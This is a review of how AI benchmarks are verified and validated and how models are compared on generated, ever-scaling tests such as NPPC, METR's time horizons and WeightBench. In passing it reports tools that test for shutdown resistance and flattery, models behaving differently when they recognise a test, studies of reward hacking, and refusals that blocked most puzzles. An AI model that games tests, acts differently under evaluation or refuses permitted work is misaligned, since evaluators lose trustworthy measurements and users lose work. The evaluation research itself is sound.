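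Mathematical proofs can be checked without validators. A model can write its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then checks every step, so the proof serves as a certificate. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is usually much easier than checking the proof. Nie and colleagues mention this option but prefer methods that would work for all their subjects, including film and history.

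### Models as judges of behaviour

Some tests have no correct answers because they measure how a model behaves. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Anthropic that generates such tests from a short description of a behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting shutdown. One model invents scenarios. Another talks to the model under test, playing the user and simulating any software tools. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores how strongly the behaviour appears, from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

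The researchers tested the tool on ten models instructed to behave oddly, for example by flattering users. It distinguished nine from the ordinary versions. The exception was the model instructed to promote itself, but the researchers read the conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself just as much. This is good evidence that the tool can detect strong versions of a behaviour, though subtle ones may be harder to detect.

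The researchers scored 40 conversations by hand to check the judges. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean that both ranked the conversations identically. With only 40 conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.93. The 0.86 may also overstate Opus 4.1's agreement, because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of this model and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came second with 0.75.

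Even with a reliable judge, the result depends on which model conducts the conversation. One of the oddly behaving models was supposed to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored about six points above the ordinary version when other models ran the conversation, but only one point above it when GPT-5 did. Gupta and colleagues advise against using the tool to check whether code works or a mathematical solution is right, since the judge may not be able to tell.

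A judge that only reads a transcript can't run code or look up references. The January survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that such judges may make up reasons for their verdicts in specialised fields, and describes a shift towards judges that can use tools and gather evidence. A November survey with the same main title, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), compared five of these newer judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains.

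Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which no judge can correct for. Anthropic has tried to reduce this problem in Petri, a related tool that looks for unexpected behaviour across many situations. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the tests more realistic and 70 new scenarios. A nonprofit took over the tool's development in May, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. By then, Anthropic had connected Petri to Bloom and built an add-on that runs tests with a model's real instructions and surrounding software.

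A study from Anthropic's fellowship programme examined tests for reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the intended task. Giving the testing model real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the tests' average win rate in realism comparisons from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often the models cheated did not change significantly, so the unrealistic tests may have been less misleading about this behaviour than researchers feared.

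### When exact verifiers are wrong

A fast, fully automatic verifier can still mark answers wrongly. Apple's simulator, for example, failed every answer to unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. People who look only at the scores will miss such mistakes.

Some verifiers may accept answers that break the rules. NPPC's graph colouring problem allows three colours, but the only specific error that Yang and colleagues list for it is two neighbouring nodes sharing a colour. If the code checks nothing else, a model could pass the top level by giving each of the 30 nodes a different colour. A general check on the answer's format might catch this.

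The program that marked answers during the training experiments in *BenchEvolver* may have a similar gap. If a solution's output did not match the expected output, the marking program could then compare the two as unordered sets of words and numbers. This is sensible when order doesn't matter, but on a sorting problem it would accept the unsorted input list.

Strict formats cause the opposite error. In NPPC, a JSON error counts as a wrong answer even when the solution is in the text. Its code allows some variation by trying three patterns, each looser than the last, but formatting errors still became more common at higher levels for GPT-4o, o1-mini and two of the DeepSeek models. Their scores may therefore have fallen partly because they didn't follow the instructions, rather than because they couldn't solve the problem.

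Refusals can distort scores even more. Content filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of Eisner's 600 puzzles. Counting the blocked puzzles as failures gives the model a score of 0.023 out of 1 for recovering the hidden facts, but it scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles it answered. Claude Opus 5 refused all 120 puzzles in formal notation but answered 424 of the other 480. Eisner reports the refusals separately and treats the affected scores as lower bounds.

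A scoring rule can also reward the wrong thing even when every individual check is correct. A simple program that only copied facts stated directly in Eisner's documents scored 0.737 for fact recovery. Nine of the 25 models scored lower, although five of them lost many points to refusals or failed connections. Eisner therefore also reports how often a model gets every fact right and takes the required action. The best result on this measure was 80%.

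Eisner found this weakness by marking simple programs alongside the models. One, a solver with perfect information, must score exactly 1, and another, which repeats the story, must score exactly 0, or none of the results count. Other benchmarks could test their verifiers in the same way, using deliberately wrong answers that break each rule of the problem. For NPPC's graph colouring, a single answer with 30 colours would show whether the verifier counts the colours.

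## Scaling over coverage: whether generated problems stand for real work

Scaling over coverage requires that generated problems represent real work. A verifier can check whether an answer is correct, but not whether the problem was worth solving. Operators can meet the other three requirements by raising a difficulty parameter, drawing a new seed or repairing a verifier. None of these changes to the program makes a score informative about useful work, because that depends on how closely the problems resemble what people do in places such as delivery depots and laboratories.

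### The argument from NP-completeness

Yang and colleagues argue on theoretical and practical grounds that NPPC's problems stand for many others. An algorithm can convert any problem in NP into any NP-complete problem, which in their view makes NP-complete problems a "universal framework" for testing computational problem-solving. Such problems also turn up across the economy. Delivery companies such as Amazon and FedEx plan routes for tens of thousands of vehicles, telecommunications networks have millions of nodes, and biologists assemble genomes from billions of DNA fragments. Yang and colleagues name a field of application for ten of the 12 core problems, such as resource allocation for bin packing. They name none for maximum leaf spanning tree or bandwidth, although engineers use both.

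The theoretical argument is about algorithms. Anyone with a fast method for every 3SAT formula could plan deliveries by converting the planning problems into formulas. A language model that solves some formulas with 80 variables has no such method, and the converted problems would be far too large for it. NPPC's biggest travelling salesman problem, for example, has 40 cities. A simple conversion needs 1,600 variables, one for each statement of the form "city 12 comes fifth". It also needs 31,200 clauses just to stop two cities from sharing a position, before distances are included.

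Yang and colleagues argue against using 3SAT alone because converting other problems into it adds overhead and loses their structure. These are good reasons to test 25 problems instead of one, but they apply equally to converting any other problem into one of the 25. A hospital can convert its nurse rosters into bin packing problems, yet a model's score on bin packing may not predict how well it would write the rosters.

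The practical argument shows that NP-complete problems matter, but not that NPPC's instances resemble real ones. Forty cities is far fewer than a delivery company's millions of addresses, and real routes must also fit delivery times, drivers' hours and the size of the van.

Sometimes the textbook problem has the wrong goal. The shortest common superstring is a classic simplified model of genome assembly. Suppose the true sequence is GATATATATC and a machine reads it in overlapping pieces of four letters. The distinct pieces are GATA, ATAT, TATA and TATC. The shortest string that contains all four is GATATATC, which is missing one of the repeated ATs. Real genomes are full of repeats, so a biologist who submitted the shortest string would often be wrong.

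NPPC's prompts also leave out a large part of the work, which is finding out what the problem is. A dispatcher may have to discover that a customer accepts parcels only before noon, or that the company would rather burn more fuel than deliver late. In a prompt such as "find a tour no longer than 300", those questions are already settled. In the solver experiments by Wang and colleagues, models often made mistakes when turning a description into a formal problem, even though the descriptions were complete.

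Tests with more realistic tasks have this weakness too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both people and models. But METR points out in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. It compares a two-hour task in its collection to two hours of work by a new employee, not by someone who already knows the project.

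### What nine models can show

Yang and colleagues' numerical evidence is a comparison with three established tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU, and LMArena (the voting site formerly called ChatbotArena). Each comparison covers nine of the ten models because one model's score is missing each time. The 95% intervals below come from the standard approximation for a correlation between nine pairs of scores.

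| Test | Correlation with NPPC | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.798 | 0.010 | 0.28 to 0.96 |
| LMArena | 0.821 | 0.007 | 0.34 to 0.96 |
| MMLU | 0.553 | 0.123 | −0.18 to 0.89 |

Yang and colleagues take the LMArena result as a sign that NPPC "aligns well with practical model utility". They suggest that the correlation with MMLU is weaker, and not statistically significant, because MMLU puts more weight on factual knowledge. But the intervals overlap too much to tell whether NPPC correlates more strongly with one test than the other. The MMLU scores also lie within nine points of each other, which leaves little variation to correlate. The nine models are not fully independent data points either, since they include two versions of DeepSeek-V3 and several other close relatives.

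Removing a single model can change how closely NPPC scores match those on other benchmarks. Across nine models, the correlation with GPQA Diamond is 0.80. It rises to 0.92 without DeepSeek-R1-32B, which scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond but only 17% on NPPC, where it had to stop after 7,500 tokens. The correlation with LMArena, across a slightly different set of nine, falls from 0.82 to 0.75 without GPT-4o-mini. Both comparisons then cover the same eight models, and NPPC looks closer to GPQA Diamond's science questions than to LMArena's user preferences. With all nine models in each set, it looks about equally close to both.

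More models would narrow the intervals, but stronger models tend to do better on everything. Across those eight models, GPQA Diamond and LMArena have a correlation of 0.71, although answering physics questions has little in common with writing responses that website visitors prefer. A correlation of about 0.8 with NPPC is therefore roughly what any reasonable test of general ability would show. This correlation is weak evidence that skill at vertex cover in particular is closely related to useful work.

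### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced this difficulty, because they cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly to check a questionnaire against it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply psychologists' methods to language-model benchmarks. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence of it, and NPPC has some of them.

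| Kind of validity | Question | Evidence for NPPC |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | Routing and packing are real problems |
| Content | Do the tasks represent every important part of the phenomenon? | 25 problem types, all in text and fully stated |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with tests of similar things? | Correlation of 0.80 with GPQA Diamond |
| Discriminant | Do they agree less with tests of different things? | Too few models to tell |
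| Criterion | Do they go with results outside the test? | Only the votes on LMArena |

According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), content validity depends on whether an evaluation covers everything it should or "only an easily measurable subset". Covering only such a subset is a particular risk for ever-scaling benchmarks, because their designers choose problems partly for how easily the answers can be checked. A better criterion than votes would be whether models with higher NPPC scores plan cheaper delivery routes for an actual company, but Yang and colleagues report no such comparison.

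Many other benchmarks have less support than NPPC. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition at all, and almost half had no reported validation. Professional exams are a familiar example. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) repeats Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's point that lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

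In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, the largest test of convergent and discriminant validity covered here, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. After they excluded eight for saturation or formatting problems, benchmarks of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed with each other as closely as benchmarks of the same ability.

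The answers to individual questions gave the same result. Desai and colleagues took pairs of benchmarks and predicted answers they had held back, first giving each model one ability for both benchmarks and then a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second ability improved the predictions by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, so a model's reasoning and knowledge scores gave nearly the same information.

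Two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice or a model acting as judge, tended to agree, and this effect was about twice as strong as that of a shared subject. NPPC's problems all use the same prompt template and JSON answer format, so some of the agreement between them may also come from the format.

A benchmark can also measure something other than what it is named for. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on the reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other tests of bias.

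Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability from their correlations, but they suggest doing so as a next step. Their data are public, so the operators of a generated benchmark could run it on some of the same models and check whether it predicts anything that general ability does not. That would be a much better test than one based on nine models and three leaderboards.

### Generated tests beyond puzzles

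Generators now produce tasks that look much less like textbook puzzles. A simple method is to chain small operations together. *PACIFIC* (Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues, 2025), a framework from IBM, requires a model to follow instructions written as code and work out the result without running the code. The model might start with 4 and find the next perfect square, 9. It then takes the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 2, and names the corresponding day, counting Sunday as 0. Finally, it moves each letter of "tuesday" back one place in the alphabet to get "stdrczx".

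The generator can lengthen the chain, from 3 to 15 instructions in the experiment, or aim for longer outputs. Reference code computes the expected results, and a program compares them with the model's. Dreyfuss and colleagues report that accuracy fell as the chains and outputs got longer, and that the harder settings distinguished between advanced models. Each instruction is easy enough for a first-year computer science student, so much of the difficulty probably comes from small errors accumulating, as p^L describes. Programming does involve predicting what code will do, but a programmer who needed the result would run the code.

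*MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates pictures instead. It has 13 types of task, including mazes, tangled ropes and fences with gaps, and each type has an easy and a hard setting. In the reasoning tasks, the model answers a question about a picture, such as whether a rope is knotted, and a program compares the answer with one computed from the scene. In the planning tasks, the model makes a series of moves, such as shifting plugs until no ropes cross, and a simulator checks whether it has succeeded.

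All 13 models averaged higher on reasoning than on planning. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.5% on reasoning and 49.8% on planning, far ahead of GPT-5.6-Sol with 24.3% and 19.8%. People scored at least 83% on every task in an earlier release. Ge and colleagues conclude that models find it harder to act on spatial relations than to recognise them. Some of the gap may come from the scoring, since random answers get 7.9% on reasoning but only 0.5% on planning, where a whole series of moves has to work.

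They also asked video-generating models to show the planning tasks being solved. The best model's videos ended in the correct position 35.2% of the time, but none of the 1,890 videos from all the models followed the rules throughout. A verifier that checked only the last frame would have passed many of them.

In *LUCA*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the outcome and how a model reached it. Their generator builds artificial organisms whose genes raise or lower one another's activity. A model can block or boost genes and observe the effect on three traits, using up to 31 experiments for an organism of 20 genes. It must then predict the effect of changing two genes at once. If the organism is diseased, the model must also name the fault before trying a cure. The generator can add genes, connections, noise and hidden genes. Because the simulator contains the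 whole network, a program can mark the prediction, the diagnosis and the cure separately.

On organisms of medium difficulty, four of the seven language models scored at least 0.90 for cures but no more than 0.55 for diagnosis. In one session with an easier organism, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly concluded that gene G012 was stuck on. Blocking it brought every trait back to normal, but the real fault was that G018 was stuck off. When the fault was a signal that never switched off, the models ran the experiment that could have revealed it in 36 of 56 sessions, but only one session earned any credit for the diagnosis, and it earned half credit.

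For large organisms, a high prediction score is poor evidence of the understanding that the test is meant to measure. At 640 genes, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.917 after changing only 16 of them, which is too few to learn how the network works as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 526 and scored 0.926. Guessing earns about 0.67, because usually only one of the three traits changes. Gogleva and colleagues added a note in November 2026 that later corrections to the software may change some of the results.

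The organisms are not presented as realistic biology. All the names are invented so that models can't rely on remembered facts. A biologist's knowledge of real genes, which is a large part of the job, would be useless here. Every organism also settles into a steady state, which rules out anything like a daily rhythm.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) comes closer to an actual research task. A model receives the weights of another neural network (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and has to interpret or change them without training the network. The 42 tasks fall into five groups. GPT-6.1-sol attempted only nine of the 13 repair tasks.

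| Task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what a network does | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repair a fault | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Recognise that an edit is impossible | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Write a working network from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compress a network without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

The models could read small networks and write new ones, but they were poor at compression. Claude's 0.492 on impossible edits is about what guessing would score. All these scores are lower bounds, because the software gives zero to any run it flags for possible rule-breaking until a person reviews it, and no one had yet reviewed the flagged runs.

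The difficulty should grow exponentially with the level L, as v₀ × g^L. In one task, the model has to find neurons that never fire, which means tracing 3 layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2. Level 3 would need 27 layers, but the current limit is 24. Marasini and colleagues ran every test at the default level with one seed, so their results don't show how well the scaling works.

To mark an edit automatically, they had to turn "a good repair" into a formula:

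S = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c)

G is the improvement as a share of what was possible, D is the damage to the network's other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and c is the share of the computing budget used. With the constant set at 2.23, a 10% loss in other abilities lowers the score by 20%. That penalty might be much too small for a network that steers a vehicle. A program can apply the formula to any number of repairs, but someone still has to decide how much damage to accept for a given improvement.

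### Work that resists generation

In all these tests, a program has the correct answers about a small artificial world. No such program exists for much valuable work, and lengthening a task is harder than adding cities to a tour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports how far models get with longer work. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original chart, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

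The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of hard tasks. METR (2026) had already acknowledged in January that its collection had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. With so few, an estimate depends on a handful of results and is very uncertain. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart, "the most famous chart in AI", might soon be obsolete.

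Long tasks take a lot of work to add. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take 40 hours would require 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work for one person. The operators of NPPC can add a level by changing a number. But a 40-hour project usually has parts that depend on one another and early decisions whose consequences appear only later. Someone has to invent these, because adding more items to a two-hour project doesn't create them.

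METR also added tasks that require judgement. One was to design a new AI evaluation, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program could check that a proposed evaluation runs and produces a number, but METR needed its own researchers to decide whether that number would be useful.

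Restricting a benchmark to problems with quick, exact verifiers therefore reduces its coverage, because it leaves out work whose quality people have to judge. It also favours the work that models are best at, because developers can use the same verifiers for reinforcement learning, which Newsroom America credits with much of the progress in coding and mathematics. As a result, a high score on checkable tasks is likely to overstate how well a model does the rest of a job.

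Suppose a program can check 40% of the tasks in a job, and a model gets 95% of those right. Its success rate on the whole job could be anywhere from 38%, if it fails all the other tasks, to 98%, if it gets them all right. Generating a million more checkable tasks would not narrow that range. To narrow it, someone would have to judge at least a sample of the other 60%, which is the work that automatic checking was supposed to avoid.

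## Comparing models fairly when the test keeps changing

People use benchmarks mainly to compare models, so a benchmark needs comparable scores as well as useful tasks and a correct verifier. A comparison is fair when equal scores mean equal ability at the benchmark's tasks. Static benchmarks make this easier because every model answers the same questions. In an ever-scaling benchmark, two models may be tested a year apart on different instances at different difficulty levels, and any of these differences can produce a gap between their scores.

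### The luck of the draw

Suppose a model's true success rate at some level is p and the generator draws N instances. The share that the model solves has a standard error, or typical distance from p, of

√(p(1 − p) / N)

With NPPC's 90 instances per level, the standard error of a score near 50% is 5.3 percentage points, so two equally able models could easily score 45% and 55%.

The error in the gap between models A and B also depends on how far their results move together. If ρ is the correlation between their results, then

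Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2ρ√(Var(A) × Var(B))

When each model gets its own instances, the correlation between their scores (ρ) is zero, and the gap between their average scores has a standard error of about 7.5 points. If both models get the same instances and ρ is 0.5, the standard error falls to 5.3 points, the same improvement as doubling the number of instances.

The correlation exists because some instances are harder than others at the same level. For example, both models might solve 90% of one half of the instances and 10% of the other half. Then ρ is 0.64, and the standard error of the gap is 4.5 points. If every instance at a level were equally hard, ρ would be zero, and testing both models on the same instances would not make the comparison more precise.

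Suppose that out of 90 shared instances, both models solve 35, neither solves 34, A alone solves 15 and B alone solves 6. A's total is 50 and B's is 41, a gap of ten points. Only the 21 instances on which they differ affect the gap, and its standard error is

√(15 + 6 − (15 − 6)² / 90) / 90

or 5.0 points. Someone who knew only the two totals, and assumed separate instances, would calculate 7.4 points and have much less reason to think that A is better.

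Yang and colleagues seem to have given at least some of their models the same instances. The prompts for the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 totaled exactly 31,490,957 tokens each. DeepSeek-R1's totaled 21,600 more, which is two extra tokens for each of the 10,800 instances. The published intervals each cover only one model, so readers can't calculate the paired error. The researchers still could, because the software saves each instance and response.

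The comparison also depends on which problems are in the test, and drawing more instances of the same problems does not reduce that uncertainty. With 10,800 instances, the standard error of a model's overall average is at most half a point, so the gap between o3-mini's 51% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 49% is larger than the random choice of instances would explain. But o3-mini leads by 53 points on graph colouring, and Claude would be ahead overall if that problem were left out. Claude leads by 33 points on minimum sum of squares. If the 12 problems are a sample from a much wider range, the standard error of the two-point gap is 7 or 8 points.

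### Tuning the levels on particular models

NPPC's designers checked its difficulty levels with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, so the levels might suit those two models better or worse than others. Yang and colleagues reply that "this is not circular reasoning", because people first set the problem sizes using theory and their knowledge of each problem, then used the models' results only to order settings of similar difficulty and check the range.

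The reply is partly right. The generator builds the same instances whatever the models do, and reordering the levels does not change a model's overall average. Yang and colleagues also say that the progression from easy to hard holds across different kinds of model, but their own results contain exceptions. On the superstring problem, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 81% at level 4 to 31% at level 8, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved. Between levels 8 and 9 of bin packing, where the number of bins doubles and each bin gets smaller, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 29% to 6% and o3-mini rose from 17% to 42%. In both cases the order was right for DeepSeek-R1, which was used in the tuning, but wrong for the other model.

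The choice of range matters more than the order, because the range affects averages. If designers look for settings at which DeepSeek-R1 fails, they will tend to find its particular weaknesses. That may be one reason it fell behind o3-mini at level 10. It may also get worse faster than o3-mini as problems grow. Telling the two explanations apart would require a second set of levels tuned on other models.

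*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare measurement of this effect, using a static benchmark. The researchers started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven chosen models got wrong. To check whether this was unfair to the seven, they repeated the selection, leaving out one model at a time, and tested the omitted model on the resulting questions. Omitted models of middling ability scored within three points of the average of the models still in the group, and the ranking stayed the same. Huang and colleagues conclude that the selection carries over to new models with almost no bias.

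Their figures also show a small penalty for belonging to the group. Llama-3.3-70B scored 52.9% on the questions chosen without Llama in the group and 46.9% on the final set. The difference comes entirely from 191 questions that only Llama got wrong, which were included only because it was in the group. The penalty was smaller for the other five models with published results, down to less than a point for Mistral-Large-675B. A new model as good as Llama would avoid this penalty and could score several points higher.

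The calibration also went out of date quickly. Huang and colleagues fixed the group of seven models on 24 August 2026, when their published scores ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%. By 14 October they had tested 108 models, of which only 29 scored within that range and 22 scored above it, with the best at 91.6%. They put the range's "calibration lifetime" at about six weeks. Progress may not explain all of this, because the seven were all open-weight models and some stronger models may already have existed.

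The questions still separated models after the range had gone out of date. Huang and colleagues call this the benchmark's "discriminative lifetime". They published the difficulty of each question so others can select a new set. The operators of a generator can also add harder levels. But a description such as "level 10 is where the best models fail" needs a date and a list of models, or it will soon be false.

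### Linking scores from different years

Adding levels makes scores harder to compare. If one model scored 73% at an old level in 2025 and another scores 50% at a new level in 2026, the percentages alone don't show which model is better.

Exam boards have the same problem when they set a new paper, and they often solve it by repeating some questions. Suppose spring candidates average 60% on both the repeated questions and the rest of their paper, while autumn candidates average 70% on the repeated questions and 60% on the rest. The autumn group is stronger, so its other questions must have been harder, and the board can adjust the marks. This works only if the repeated questions haven't leaked, because a leak would make the later group look more able than it is.

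An ever-scaling benchmark can compare models by reusing a difficulty level with new questions. The operators test each new model on fresh problems at an old level as well as at the new one. This removes the risk of leaked questions, but a model may still score higher because it was trained on problems from the same generator.

Item response theory turns such shared results into a single scale for test-takers and questions. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, is the formula used earlier to show how questions lose their value when they are too hard:

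p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

Here a is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the question or level, both measured in logits. A model's logit at a level is the natural logarithm of its odds of success, p / (1 − p). If the old level has difficulty 0, a model that scores 73% there has an ability of 1. If the same model scores 27% at the new level, that level has a difficulty of 2. A newer model that scores 50% at the new level must then have an ability of 2. The formula predicts that it would score 88% at the old level, so its 50% is a better result than the first model's 73%.

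The calculation assumes that one number describes a model's ability at every level. On NPPC's 3-dimensional matching problem, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91% at level 7 and o3-mini scored 38%, so DeepSeek-R1 led by 2.8 logits. At level 10, DeepSeek-R1 scored 2% and o3-mini scored 20%, which put o3-mini ahead by 2.5 logits. The Rasch model doesn't allow the order of two models to change between levels, so the link between two years would depend heavily on which level the operators repeated.

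*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption of a single ability on a larger scale. The analysis began with METR's tasks, grouped by how long they take people. Before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 points a year. Afterwards it rose by 37 points a year, while progress on tasks of under a minute nearly stopped. Models seemed to have begun improving mainly at harder tasks.

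A Rasch model with one steadily rising ability gives almost the same pattern, with increases of 39 points a year on longer tasks and 2 on the shortest. AI models were already solving nearly all of the shortest tasks, so those scores had little room to rise, while the longer tasks were at a difficulty where a small gain in ability raises the success rate a lot. The Rasch model fits less well for tasks of more than four hours, where it gives an increase of 13 points a year and the actual increase was 21.

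METR's data can't show whether the models caused that extra gain, because developers usually run newer models with newer agent software. Meng and colleagues therefore used results from LiveCodeBench, where models write code directly from a problem statement. The results covered 66 models and 1,055 problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. The researchers estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only, used that estimate to predict its results on the hard ones, and compared the prediction with its actual results.

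Models released after September 2024 did better on hard problems than predicted, by about 0.40 logits, which is enough to raise a success rate from 18% to 25%. Before a small correction, the estimate was 0.72 when only easy problems set the scale and 0.32 when only medium ones did. It also depends a good deal on OpenAI's models, and the interval that allows for differences between model families includes zero. This is reasonable evidence that linking through easy levels slightly underrates newer models on hard programming problems, but it doesn't show the same for vertex cover.

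Linking also needs models that operators can still run. Meng and colleagues point out that companies no longer serve the leading models from before September 2024, so nobody can test them on anything new. Downloadable models such as DeepSeek-R1 remain available, but DeepSeek-R1 solved so few instances at NPPC's top level that it could hardly link that level to a harder one. Operators would have to join levels through a chain of models, each overlapping with the next. With 90 instances and success rates near 50%, one link has a standard error of about 0.3 logits. After nine links, the accumulated error would be about 0.9 logits, enough to turn a 50% success rate into 71%.

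### Comparing models after the scores have saturated

Stored answers may help compare models that have already solved a level. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) tests whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts its success on hard ones. The study sorts models by half-year of release and counts a question as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year all got it right. A language model then judges pairs of correct answers to these questions against each other, including the models' reasoning and use of tools. The study uses these judgments to estimate each new model's ability and checks the estimate against results on harder questions, whose difficulty ratings stay fixed from one half-year to the next.

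Across 16 models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline without the judge. But this baseline is easy to beat because it assigns every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, and new models are usually better. A baseline that continued the recent trend would be a harder test.

The method failed when a new kind of model appeared. It underestimated the mathematical ability of the first reasoning models of early 2025 by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a Rasch scale, an error of 2.1 means predicting 50% for a model that would score 89%. Many companies don't publish their models' reasoning, and hiding it also raised the error three- or fourfold in coding, science and cybersecurity. For a generated benchmark, raising the level is more reliable than this method. The method would be most useful for retired models, which can't be tested at a new level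 but whose complete answers at an old one may still be available.

Another approach links tests through the models they have in common. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) treats each benchmark that two models have both taken as a match, which the model with the higher score wins. An Elo system, like the one used for chess players, turns the results for 288 models on 452 benchmarks into ratings. Benchmarks that still separate the best recent models count for more. This method avoids averaging percentages from tests of different difficulty, but a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of forty. The scores also come from public reports, and developers choose which results to publish.

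### Budgets, formats and other conditions

Comparing two models on identical problems can still be unfair if the test conditions suit one better than the other. The most important condition is often how much computation each model may use to reach an answer.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. The models could keep submitting answers until they ran out of tokens or began to repeat themselves. The gains varied greatly between benchmarks.

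| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On those, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while newer ones mostly kept improving with larger budgets. A small budget can therefore hide part of the difference between model generations.

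McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25.2 points when the model was told after each attempt whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it wasn't. Even the smaller gain overstates the models' ability, because a user with no answer key would not know which submission to trust. On NP-complete problems, by contrast, a model that can run code can test its own answers and submit only one that works.

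This makes the budget especially important on a benchmark like NPPC. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Evaluating o3-mini cost about 50 times as much as evaluating GPT-4o-mini, so the same money would buy roughly 50 attempts by the cheaper model. At level 3 of 3SAT, GPT-4o-mini solved 17% of instances in one attempt and o3-mini solved 72%. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would let GPT-4o-mini solve practically all the level 3 instances. At level 5, they would raise its score from 2% to 64%, still below o3-mini's 82%. The real gains would be smaller because a model tends to fail the same instances repeatedly. Even so, a model that solves more instances per attempt may not solve more for the same money.

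Measuring in tokens can also favor one model over another. Yang and colleagues' prompts came to 9% more tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet than for GPT-4o, probably because the two models split text differently. An equal token limit would then allow Claude slightly less text.

Answer formats can matter more than budgets. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, a model scored 20.8% when a program searched its free-form answers for a letter from A to D. The same model scored 93.9% on the same questions when it was told to put its final letter in a marked box. In another case, the prompt illustrated the format with a Chinese character often used to number options. Mistral-Large-675B copied that style and came last with 58.2% because the scoring program couldn't read its answers. After a change to the prompt, it scored 83.9% and came first. Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of 60,389 answers to the same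 fault, so the fault changed the ranking as well as the scores.

A lenient rule can be unfair too. Huang and colleagues' public leaderboard originally searched a response for an answer letter whenever the model left out the required box. This favored models that ignored the instructions over those that followed them. Correcting the problem changed 185 of 215 published scores, 49 of them by more than ten points. The leaderboard now shows the strict and lenient scores side by side. NPPC's software also accepts loosely formatted answers, but it applies the same rules to every model.

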